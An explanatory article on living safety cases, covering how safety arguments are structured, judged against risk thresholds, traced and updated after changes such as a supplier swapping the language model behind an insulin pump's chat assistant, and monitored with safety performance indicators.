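# Living safety cases: keeping a safety argument current and judging it against several thresholds

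## What is a safety case, and what makes one "living"?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use. A living safety case is one that its owner keeps revising for as long as the system runs. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and medical devices, usually because a regulator or a customer has to decide whether the system may operate. Engineers have used them for decades, and researchers and developers have more recently begun adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

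Published definitions of a safety case differ little. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines it as documented evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, quoted by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, adds that the case must be comprehensible. Authors most often leave out the argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), which draws on experience of reviewing industrial safety cases, describes documents that contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) but left the reader to guess how they related to safety. Kelly concluded that a company can have a document called "the Safety Case" without having a safety case.

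### The parts, in one small example

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, so this one needs context that defines its terms. A design document identifies the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, roughly to the point where the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

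The argument runs through the hazard log, the maker's list of known hazards. It has three entries, so the top claim rests on three smaller ones:

- The maker has sufficiently reduced the risk that the patient's blood sugar falls below the safe minimum.
- The maker has sufficiently reduced the risk that it rises above the safe maximum.
- The maker has sufficiently reduced the risk that the pump gives the patient an infection.

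Engineers break each of these three claims down further until they reach claims that a piece of evidence, such as a test report or an analysis, can support directly. The step from the three claims to the top one also depends on the assumption that the hazard log is complete. An assumption is a statement the author puts forward without support.

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds, would undermine a claim or the step from evidence to claim. Hawkins calls defeaters "challenges" and distinguishes rebutting from undercutting ones. A rebutting challenge is evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, a pump's maker claims that a certain failure cannot happen, but service records show that it has. An undercutting challenge attacks the support for a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. If the pumps leaving the factory differ from the design document, an analysis of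 the documented design is no longer good evidence about the pump at the bedside.

Hawkins raises five challenges against the pump. One comes from experience with other infusion pumps, whose materials gave some patients allergic reactions. The hazard log doesn't list allergic reactions, so the maker has to add them, along with a fourth hazard claim. Another challenge, that users might modify the pump, fails because tests before release show the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins advises keeping a record of challenges even after the maker has settled them, so that later readers can see which doubts came up and how the maker answered them.

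An author who sets out to show that a pump is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make the active search for defeaters a central part of their method in *Assurance 2.0*.

### Two ways of writing it down

Many safety cases are written as ordinary prose, but long cross-referenced text makes the structure hard to see. Two notations are common. Adelard, the consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield worked, developed claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). Goal structuring notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains it. The table follows Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), and uses the pump as its example.

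| Part | In CAE | In GSN | For the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal (rectangle) | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Reasoning | Argument (optional) | Strategy (parallelogram) | Go through each hazard in the log |
| Evidence | Evidence | Solution (circle) | A test report |
| Context | Text attached to the claim | A separate context symbol | The user's guide |
| Assumption | A form of evidence, in Bishop and Bloomfield's scheme | Oval marked "A" | The hazard log is complete |
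| Defeater | No separate element in Bishop and Bloomfield's scheme | Dashed arrow to the part under challenge; a cross on that part if the challenge succeeds | Other pumps have caused allergic reactions |

GSN also has an oval marked "J" for a justification, which explains why the author chose a claim or strategy. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads show context. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

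Having explicit links matters more for keeping a case current than which of the two notations is used. With either one, an engineer can start from a piece of evidence that has changed and follow the links up to every claim that depends on it. Neither notation fixes a bad argument, and the GSN standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

### From rule books to arguments

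Safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and spread after accidents. Hawkins names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Before then, regulators mostly published detailed rules, such as construction codes, and operators showed safety by complying with them. Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash discredited that arrangement. Kelly points out that both industries already had safety standards, but their designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. Regulators responded by requiring operators to make the argument for safety themselves. By 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield could list military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that required an explicit safety case. A Ministry of Defence standard also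 required a separate reasoned justification for software.

Before arguing that a system is safe, an operator must settle what it is for. "Context-free safety is impossible to argue", Kelly writes, and invites the reader to try it with a house-brick. A brick that is harmless in a wall is lethal when it falls from a scaffold. Likewise, an insulin pump that is safe with trained staff who follow the guide may be dangerous with a patient who has never read it. The operator therefore states the scope of the safety case, and the argument gives no assurance outside that scope.

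Scope is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that the stated use will often be wide release, with many people using the model for open-ended purposes. They say the developer should specify who gets access, how they get it, and which safeguards are running.

### How safe is safe enough

A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and engineers often simply multiply the two:

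risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Kelly calls absolute safety an unobtainable goal, so every safety case needs a safety threshold, which is a limit on acceptable risk or on some measurable stand-in for it. A single case can have several thresholds. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives the example of a control system with three hazards. The engineers claim that they have eliminated one hazard, that another has a probability below one in a million per year, which is the limit for catastrophic hazards, and that the remaining one has a probability below one in a thousand per year.

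Thresholds of this kind usually state severity and probability separately, because very different risks can have the same product of the two. In a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if each year brings a chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. At that probability, an event that kills exactly 1,000 people amounts to 0.0001 expected deaths a year. A machine with a one in ten thousand chance of killing a single worker each year gives the same figure, but few people would regard the two as the same problem.

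Thresholds can also apply to functions, the individual things a system does. An insulin pump, for example, delivers insulin and displays last week's doses, and an error in the display will rarely hurt anyone as fast as an error in the dose. Engineers often assign each function an integrity level, on a scale of how much rigour the hazard requires.

A system can meet a threshold without anyone being confident that it does. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks with seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is roughly 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence in components that are judgements about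 the future. The calculation treats the components as independent, and several separate lines of argument for the same claim would lower the confidence needed in each, but a full safety case has far more than seven components.

British employers must do more than keep risk below a fixed limit. Since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, they have had to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, this means a company must take a precaution unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company may skip a precaution whenever its cost, C, is greater than the value of the harm it would prevent, B. Under ALARP, it may do so only when C is greater than k × B, where k is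 greater than 1. The multiplier k has no fixed value, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, expects companies to justify it from the circumstances.

Suppose an extra sensor would cost a pump maker £300,000 and prevent harm worth £200,000. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the maker would probably still have to fit it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

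The Executive combines the duty with limits. It treats some risks as too great whatever the benefit, and others as so small that it will not usually ask for further precautions. People may tolerate the risks in between in return for a benefit, provided the company keeps them ALARP. The law applies the duty at every level of risk, although people often wrongly assume that it covers only this middle band, or that a risk in the band is automatically ALARP.

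### A case for approval and a case for use

A company can write its safety case once, win approval and then leave the document on a shelf. Hawkins calls the result "shelf-ware". Such a case is weak because much of it is still a forecast on the day of approval. A company usually writes the first version before the system has operated, as Kelly and McDermid note, so it relies on estimates of how the system will behave. It will almost inevitably have to revise the case, even if neither the system nor the rules change. In the pump example, the maker has to show that people use the pump as the guide directs. The evidence is to be training records and audit reports, some of which cannot exist until patients are using the pump.

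Bishop and Bloomfield already called the safety case a "living document" in 1998. They expected its basic structure to stay much the same while the evidence changed. For example, measured test coverage would replace planned coverage. They also described conditional acceptance, where a system goes into service on plausible but unverified assumptions and its operators monitor named areas of concern.

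The owner of a living case therefore has to keep monitoring safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, and looking for new defeaters. The owner also uses the case to make decisions. Examples in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) include whether to deploy a system, whether to change it and when to retire it. The text need not change constantly, and the guidance calls for version control so that a reader can tell the current case from an obsolete one.

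An author can also write an expiry condition into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues' AI example leaves a margin for improvements to the model after release, including a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

"Living", "dynamic" and "through-life" mean nearly the same thing, and authors often use more than one of them. "Through-life" emphasizes that the safety case is kept current until the system is retired. "Dynamic" sometimes implies that software does part of the updating.

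A safety case can become outdated when the system, its surroundings, or what people will accept changes. New control software changes the pump, so the maker has to work out which tests still apply. If a hospital starts sending pumps home with patients, the pump is unchanged and the old test results are still correct, but those tests may have covered only nurses on a ward, and the safety case must now cover a patient alone at night. People can also learn something about a system or its surroundings that was true all along, as with the allergic reactions.

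A change in what people will accept is easier to miss, because nothing physical has to change. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight and brought down a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a requirement on inadvertent deployment, which Kelly and McDermid use to show how a new rule can challenge an existing safety case. Health Canada has been moving medical devices from ALARP towards "as far as possible", a standard that gives makers less room to cite cost as a reason for not reducing a risk. What ALARP requires can also become stricter without a new rule. If the extra sensor had cost £3 million, fifteen times the value of the harm it would prevent, the maker could probably have justified leaving it out. If the price then falls to £50,000, that justification is gone, and the claim that the pump is adequately safe may be false even though the pump hasn't changed.

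## What puts a safety case out of date, and how is a change traced through it?

Someone has to work out which part of a safety case a change has damaged before the owner can repair it. Kelly and McDermid start from what a safety argument takes as given: the system's requirements, the evidence about the system, and the context in which the claims hold, including the assumptions. A change in the world affects the argument through one of these. A new regulation changes the requirements, service records can contradict the evidence, and an aircraft flying outside its stated operating limits no longer matches the context.

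AI products change more often, and in more ways, than most engineered systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. AI developers retrain their models, update the data and connect new tools, and any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results. A company that rents a model from a supplier may not learn that the supplier has changed it.

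Suppose the maker of the insulin pump adds a chat assistant that answers patients' questions about the pump. The assistant runs on a language model rented from a supplier, looks up passages in the user's guide, and cannot change a dose. The table shows where some common changes would first damage the assistant's safety case.

| Change | Part of the safety case it hits first | Example |
|---|---|---|
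| New model version | Evidence, because earlier tests describe a different model | The test answers all came from the old version |
| Retraining | Evidence, even for behaviour the developer didn't mean to change | Training for friendlier answers also makes the assistant readier to suggest a dose |
| New tool or data source | Context, because the system can now reach more than its description says | The assistant can read the patient's glucose measurements |
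| Supplier's unannounced update | Evidence and context, without the owner's knowledge | The version named in the safety case is no longer the one running |
| New users | Context, especially assumptions about what users know | Parents start asking on behalf of small children |
| New attack | Evidence that the safeguards work, or an assumption about what attackers can do | Someone publishes a phrase that gets past the assistant's refusals |
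| Newly found hazard | The assumption that the hazard log is complete | Patients use the assistant as an emergency line |

Some changes don't appear in any engineering document. Kelly and McDermid's example is the warning buzzer in the cab of a British train. The safety case assumes that drivers will notice the buzzer and act. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex without acting on it. The equipment would still work, but the assumption, which may never have been written down, would be false.

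### The York method

When Kelly and McDermid wrote, British rules already required owners to revise their safety cases but gave little advice on how to do it. The railway regulations of 1994, for example, required revision "whenever it is appropriate". From published work and discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, Kelly and McDermid concluded that engineers struggled to see which changes mattered and to trace their indirect effects, partly because many safety cases left their assumptions unstated. The first three steps of their five-step method establish how a change damages the safety case, and the last two repair the damage.

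1. Recognise the challenge. The owner routinely collects failure reports, incident records and news of rule changes, and asks of each whether it could undermine the safety case.
2. Find the affected element. An engineer restates the challenge in terms of the diagram and puts a cross on a particular piece of evidence, requirement or item of context.
3. Follow the ripple. A cross on a claim or piece of evidence puts in question whatever it supports, whatever supports it, and its fit with its context. A change of context spreads further, because claims inherit the context of the claims above them, so everything underneath is in question too.
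4. Decide on recovery. The engineer considers whether to relax the requirement, narrow the context or find more evidence. Changing the design is another option. Any of these can damage another part of the argument, so the engineer also has to trace the effects of the repair.
5. Recover the argument. The engineer starts from the highest damaged claim and works down, restating claims where necessary, until each one connects to evidence again.

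The worked example comes from the safety case for a computer-based nuclear reactor control system. One claim is that the system responds in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After approval, the engineers learn that the timing analysis tool had a flaw, so they mark the analysis results with a cross. This undermines the 2.7-second claim and may also undermine the 5-second claim above it. But the tests still support the 5-second claim by a wide margin.

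The engineers could therefore accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair and combine it with others, or discard the analysis and build a different argument. Kelly and McDermid think the best option is probably to rerun the analysis on a corrected version of the tool, since nothing else was wrong with the analysis. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the 2.7-second claim and link it to the new results. The 5-second claim would not need to change.

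Two features of this argument kept the damage small, and an author can plan for both. The first is a safety margin, since the measured response is far enough below the limit that the figure can get worse without breaking the claim. The second is diverse evidence, since testing and analysis can fail separately, unlike two analyses that share a wrong input.

The rules for tracing a change deliberately mark everything it might affect, and an engineer then decides which marks can be dismissed. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each decision, because wrongly deciding that a change has "no impact" can hide further damage to the argument. Hawkins's advice to keep settled doubts on record serves the same purpose. *Defeater Cards* (2026) extends it with a card for each doubt that also states the assumptions behind the assessment, so that reviewers can reopen the doubt if circumstances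 change. If the tests that showed the pump to be tamper-proof assumed a supervised ward, the card would record that assumption, and the maker would know to revisit the tests once patients took pumps home.

The method can only trace a change along links that someone has drawn. A fault tree often takes its failure rates from a separate analysis of the components, and a GSN diagram normally has no line between the two. If the component analysis changes, the engineers have to know that the fault tree changes with it before they trace the change through the diagram. Kelly and McDermid suggest keeping a separate model of the links between pieces of evidence.

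### When a supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier of the pump assistant's language model retires that model and moves every customer to a new one. The maker learns this from a notice or, if the supplier sends none, from the answers to a fixed set of questions it asks the assistant every morning.

The safety case names the old model as context for its top claim. Everything below that claim inherits the context, so under the York rules the whole safety case is in question at first. An engineer then goes through it claim by claim.

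| Claim | Existing support | After the swap | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot change a dose | It has no connection to the pump's controls | Survives | Checks that nobody altered the connections during the move |
| The passages it looks up are correct | Clinicians reviewed the user's guide | Survives | Nothing |
| A patient who reports an emergency gets a phone number | A separate program checks each message before the model receives it | Survives | Checks that the program still runs first |
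| The assistant does not recommend doses | The old model's answers to 2,000 test questions | Falls | Repeats the test and adds new questions |
| Its answers agree with the guide | Reviewers graded a sample of the old model's answers | Falls | Has reviewers grade a new sample |
| A filter blocks dosing advice that the model produces anyway | Tests of the filter on the old model's answers | Falls, though the filter is unchanged | Tests the filter on the new model's answers |
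| The hazard log is complete | A review of what the old model could do | In doubt | Reviews the new model's abilities |

A claim that has lost its support may still be true. The new model could be better than the old one at declining to recommend doses, but the maker won't know until it has run the tests.

The filter is the easiest of these to misjudge, because its code hasn't changed and an engineer who looked only for altered components would clear it. But the old tests showed only that it catches dosing advice in the old model's wording. A filter that reliably blocks "take 4 units" might let through "four should be enough".

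The hazard log needs another review because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. If the new model can interpret photographs, patients may send pictures of the pump's screen and ask what to do next. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal this hazard, since none of them included a photograph.

The claims that still hold after a model swap all depend on parts of the product that work the same way whatever the model writes. A maker that expects to swap models often therefore has good reason to base as much of its argument as possible on those parts, and less on the model's good behaviour.

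Suppose the new model recommends a dose in answer to 6 of the 2,000 questions, and the safety case allows 2. The maker could improve the filter and count only the advice that gets past it, but it would have to rewrite the claim to say so. It could restrict the assistant to hospital wards, where a nurse is present. It could also try to justify a higher limit. That would probably take the least work, but it most needs an explanation, because the patients would bear the extra risk.

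### Modules

Engineers can reduce this rework by dividing a safety case into modules, each covering one part of the system. A module has a few public claims, which other modules may rely on, and its other claims are private. In GSN, a reference to another module's claim is an "away goal", and a "contract" module can connect the claims that one module relies on to the claims that another provides. If a team changes its part of the system and can still support the same public claims under the same conditions, nobody has to reopen the other modules. Otherwise, engineers can follow the links to find which modules to review.

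Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe a safety case of this kind for an underwater robot. One module covers the whole vehicle, and four others cover its hardware platform, operator, autopilot and collision-avoidance software. The public claim of the collision-avoidance module is that when the software senses a close stationary obstacle, it advises the autopilot to enter a cautious mode and slows the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second. Programmers can rewrite the software without changing the vehicle-level argument, as long as they can still support this claim. The claim also depends on claims about the sensors and the autopilot, so a less reliable sensor could invalidate it even if nobody changed the collision-avoidance software.

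Modules can also help when a system rearranges itself. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) consider fleets of robots that combine services such as distance sensing and obstacle detection in new ways while running. Engineers can't write a safety case in advance for every combination, so Mirzaei and colleagues propose writing a module for each service and each safety property it must have. Software can then assemble a safety case for each new arrangement and check it. They assume that a rearrangement alters only the connections and leaves the argument about each basic service untouched.

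That assumption is hard to defend for a language model. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and how people use it. "The model does not recommend doses" may be true with one set of instructions and false with another. The boundary around a model can still be useful, but the public claim has to list these conditions, and any change to them has to reopen the module. If another team gives the pump assistant access to glucose readings, it changes the conditions of the claim about doses, even though the model is the same.

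### The continuous-evolution pattern

For AI systems that change repeatedly, Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline of an argument, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." Four lines of support sit below it:

- The developer made the update under a formal change-control procedure.
- On safety benchmarks, the system shows no statistically significant degradation compared with its previous version or with a named alternative.
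- The safety performance indicators remain within limits that the developer declared beforehand.
- An audit trail confirms that the developer revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

The evidence consists of evaluation reports, regression tests (old tests the developer reruns to see whether anything has broken), the indicators, incident trends and records of who approved the release. Each item needs a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions, so that nobody mistakes last year's test for a test of the current model.

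Comparing an update with the previous version can miss a real increase in failures. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 safety questions and the new one fails 16. The failure rate has risen by 60%, but a standard test would find no statistically significant difference, so the update passes. Yet these results are also compatible with a true increase of about 1.6 percentage points. Asking fewer questions would make the update even more likely to pass, because small samples rarely produce significant differences.

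A non-inferiority test would avoid this problem. The developer states in advance the largest increase it will accept, then must show with a stated level of confidence that the true increase is smaller. With a margin of half a percentage point, the update in the example would fail. Lee and colleagues use this kind of test in another of their patterns, which compares an AI system with an existing process when the correct answers aren't known for certain.

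Even a good comparison with the previous version allows a slow decline, since ten updates in a row could each be worse than the last by an acceptable amount. The limits on the indicators guard against this, as long as the developer doesn't reset them with every release.

Lee and colleagues do not report using the continuous-evolution pattern for an actual system update, because their case study uses the other pattern. In that study, an AI system replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders.

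### Was the old argument ever valid?

Some safety engineers distrust the idea of updating a safety argument. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the traditional objection that if an owner has to update an argument after the system has gone into operation, the argument was invalid to begin with. On this view, a safety case exists to justify approval, and frequent revision is a sign that the approval was a mistake.

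Denney and colleagues, who work on aviation at NASA's Ames Research Center, reply that operation should confirm an already approved baseline. They separate the static parts of a safety case from the dynamic parts, and they want the owner to define what to update, when and how often. The owner then routinely refreshes the evidence with new data, without rewriting the reasoning. The owner has to reconsider the design or the argument only when the system leaves its approved baseline.

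The objection is right about some revisions. The flaw the reactor engineers found in their timing tool meant that their evidence was already unsound when the regulator accepted it. The same goes for the allergic reactions missing from the pump's hazard log. An owner who corrects such a mistake should also check what else it affected, such as other analyses by the same tool.

It does not apply to the replacement of the pump assistant's model. The old safety case named the old model and is still a good argument about that model, but it no longer describes the product that patients use.

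Forecasts are harder to classify. An engineer may have had good reasons for an estimate that proved wrong, and the owner of a new system has to rely on some estimates. The temptation described in the objection is real, though, because an author who can always fix the argument later has less reason to get it right the first time. One precaution would be to label each revision as either a correction or a response to a change. A reviewer who saw mostly corrections would have reason to doubt the parts that nobody had revised yet.

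### How much of the work can software do?

Updating a safety case by hand takes a lot of time. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) write in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that it also tends to produce inconsistencies, especially when a system changes quickly.

Software can follow links well. Kelly and McDermid built their rules into a tool and found tool support vital for anything beyond a trivial example. The tool prompted the engineer to consider every possible effect, but the engineer assessed the impact and chose which paths to pursue. Later researchers have tried to find affected claims with machine learning, language processing and formal contracts between modules, but false alarms remain a problem. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Annable and colleagues in which people still inspect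 the system and the safety case to remove false alarms.

Newer tools can also check whether a file still supports a claim. Wei and colleagues built one, ACME, to support their seven-step ACCESS method. Engineers first plan the safety case, create it, refine it, check the engineering files behind it and evaluate the whole. In the last two steps, they connect parts of the case to operating data and let software keep evaluating them.

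One of their examples is a spreadsheet of failure rates for the power supply of the robot's proximity sensor. The safety case requires a score above 90% on a standard measure of how well the design guards against single faults:

score = 1 − (rate of unprotected faults ÷ total failure rate of safety-related parts)

The parts in the spreadsheet have a total failure rate of 129 failures per billion hours, and unprotected faults account for 8.5 of those, so the score is about 93%. If an engineer swapped in a chip whose memory protection caught 90% of faults instead of 99%, the unprotected rate would rise to 17.5 and the score would fall to about 86%. ACME would recalculate the score at its next check and mark the evidence as failing, but only because someone had written a rule for this measure and linked it to the right spreadsheet.

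To measure how much time ACME saves, Wei and colleagues asked three engineers with similar expertise to develop the same two subsystems with the ACCESS method. For a power supply, the engineer who worked by hand took 505 minutes, the one with general modelling tools took 262, and the one with ACME took 87. For a navigation unit, the times were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. The manual times leave out the last two steps, which need machine-readable files, so they understate the difference. With only one engineer in each condition, the effect of the tool can't be separated from differences between the engineers. The engineers built new safety cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about the time needed to update an old one. In a separate test, ACME checked the largest collection of files from the two projects, with 5,689 elements, in about four seconds. It ran out of memory on an artificial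 collection roughly 100,000 times as large.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* adapts the idea to AI development. In its Composable Assurance Framework, each dataset, model or other component carries machine-readable assertions about its safety. Each assertion has six fields: the property, a plain-language description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which the assertion holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the component, which changes whenever the file changes. Rules combine the assertions into claims about the whole system. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it, and can block a release that breaks the developer's policy.

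Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy score of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80, and the software calculates a new score without anyone checking the documents again:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.92 is the accuracy of the average document. If most users ask about the newly added topics, their answers will depend on documents whose accuracy is closer to 0.80. Another of Zhao's rules gives a pair of models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores, so models with 0.8 and 0.6 get 0.6. Zhao calls this rule conservative, but the true figure could be as low as 0.4 if the pair is right only when both models are right and they fail on different inputs. Zhao offers the example as a proof of concept,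 and it shows that a plausible rule can easily produce a precise but wrong figure, so a person has to justify each rule for each system.

Fingerprinting a model also requires a copy of its file, which a company that rents the model usually doesn't have. The pump maker would still need notice from its supplier, or regular tests, to learn about the swap.

How much to automate depends on the developer's budget and the stakes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests tagging each claim with the expected cost of renewing its evidence. After a change, software reruns the cheap checks for claims with little impact on safety, while engineers handle complex or high-stakes claims. Zhao similarly allows for a signed expert review of matters that no metric captures well, such as ethics, and the software will not release the system without it.

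### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can draft the text of a safety case and look for faults in it. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), GPT-4 produced safety cases that were close in meaning to published ones but only moderately accurate. Closeness in meaning is a weak test of a safety argument because a single wrong number or missing "not" can reverse a claim while leaving most of the text the same.

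*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as reviewers of four safety and security cases. Under varying instructions, the models produced 960 reviews. Their average ratings were mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), but under most of the criteria and instructions, their ratings agreed less than chance would predict. An owner who consulted only one model would have received an opinion that another model's review might well contradict.

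Newer models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do today, but judging their output may remain difficult. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 machine-written defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. Two human experts had scored each defeater on whether it clearly stated what was wrong, where in the safety case the problem lay and why it mattered.

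The experts often disagreed. They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters when judging why each one mattered, about what chance would produce given how often each expert used each score. They agreed most on where the problem lay, but that agreement was only moderate.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic grader on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. It reached an average accuracy score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and its scores agreed with those of individual experts more consistently than the experts' scores agreed with each other. This could help an owner sort through hundreds of machine-written defeaters. But a grader trained on the experts' shared opinions can't show which expert was right when they differed, and the defeaters they disagreed about may be the ones that most need attention. The scores also measure how clearly a defeater is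 stated, so an engineer still has to find out whether the collider depends on that one monitoring system and what would happen if it failed.

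## How can data from operation show that a safety claim is false?

The York method begins when the owner recognises a challenge to the safety case. The owner is told about some challenges, for example through a supplier's notice or a new regulation. Others appear only in the system's operating record, and the owner will miss them without deciding beforehand what to count and what count is too high. Safety performance indicators specify both.

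In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (2021), Koopman and Kane say that an indicator needs a measured value, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that the comparison supports or undermines. An ordinary performance metric lacks at least one of these. Passengers care how smoothly a driverless car takes a corner, but smoothness may have little to do with how often the car crashes. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses matters for safety, but a 1% miss rate is not yet an indicator, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors catch.

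For the insulin pump's chat assistant, average response time is an ordinary metric. The share of conversations in which the assistant recommends a dose becomes an indicator once the maker sets a limit, say 1 in 10,000, and attaches that limit to the claim that the assistant does not recommend doses.

Koopman and Kane say that a breach falsifies the claim. One occurrence is enough if the claim is that something never happens, but most claims about risk allow a certain rate. In their example, a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If a car has such an incident, it may be the one that the safety case allowed for, and the owner has to check the whole fleet's record to find out.

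A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within limits. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator catches only some of the ways its claim can fail. Months without a breach are therefore weaker evidence for a claim than a breach is against it.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, issued by the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories. It sets criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. Its chapter on indicators distinguishes lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened, from leading ones, which are meant to give warning before it does. Collisions are a lagging indicator, and pedestrians missed by a single sensor are a leading one. Ratiu and colleagues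 go through the standard clause by clause. Among other things, it asks the developer to:

- include indicators in the safety case, without relying on lagging ones alone;
- collect breaches and use them to improve the product;
- record which version of a component each measurement came from;
- consider, with every software update, whether the indicators need updating too;
- compare what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later showed, and recalibrate (highly recommended).

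The developer chooses the indicators and their thresholds. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors, an independent assessor must audit the safety case, but the assessor can work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while the developer's own team does the detailed technical assessment. A badly chosen threshold could therefore pass the audit if the developer's engineers don't object to it.

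### Deriving indicators from doubts

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes using the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas companies often monitor whatever data they already have. An engineer goes through the safety case's claims, evidence and assumptions and asks what could happen in operation that would defeat each one. For each answer, the engineer writes down what to monitor, how to judge the data, and what result triggers a review. The paper's example is the part of a driverless car that detects objects.

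| What would defeat the argument | What the owner monitors | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does worse on the road than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The surroundings differ from those expected | Light levels, colours and surfaces in camera images | Images fall outside the range that the tests covered |
| The car is no longer the one the engineers tested | Reports of changes to sensors and processors | Any notice of a change |
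| The camera drifts out of alignment | Rate of drift | Drift is faster than the design assumed |
| Someone has changed the software | Version number | The car is running an unapproved version |

Three of the five triggers involve no failure. They indicate that the old evidence may no longer match the car or the road. The maker of the pump would notice a supplier's unannounced model update through this kind of trigger.

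The 10% trigger is deliberately early. The detector comfortably exceeded the safety requirement in tests, so it would still meet the requirement if misses rose by 10%. But that rise would suggest that something in the argument is wrong, such as the choice of test cases.

After a breach, the engineers trace its effects through the safety case. They then either record a rebuttal or act, for example by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of certain places or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. One possible rebuttal is that other sensors detected the pedestrians anyway. Another is that the conditions were unusual and are unlikely to recur. An owner under commercial pressure might use the second too readily, but another breach would count against it.

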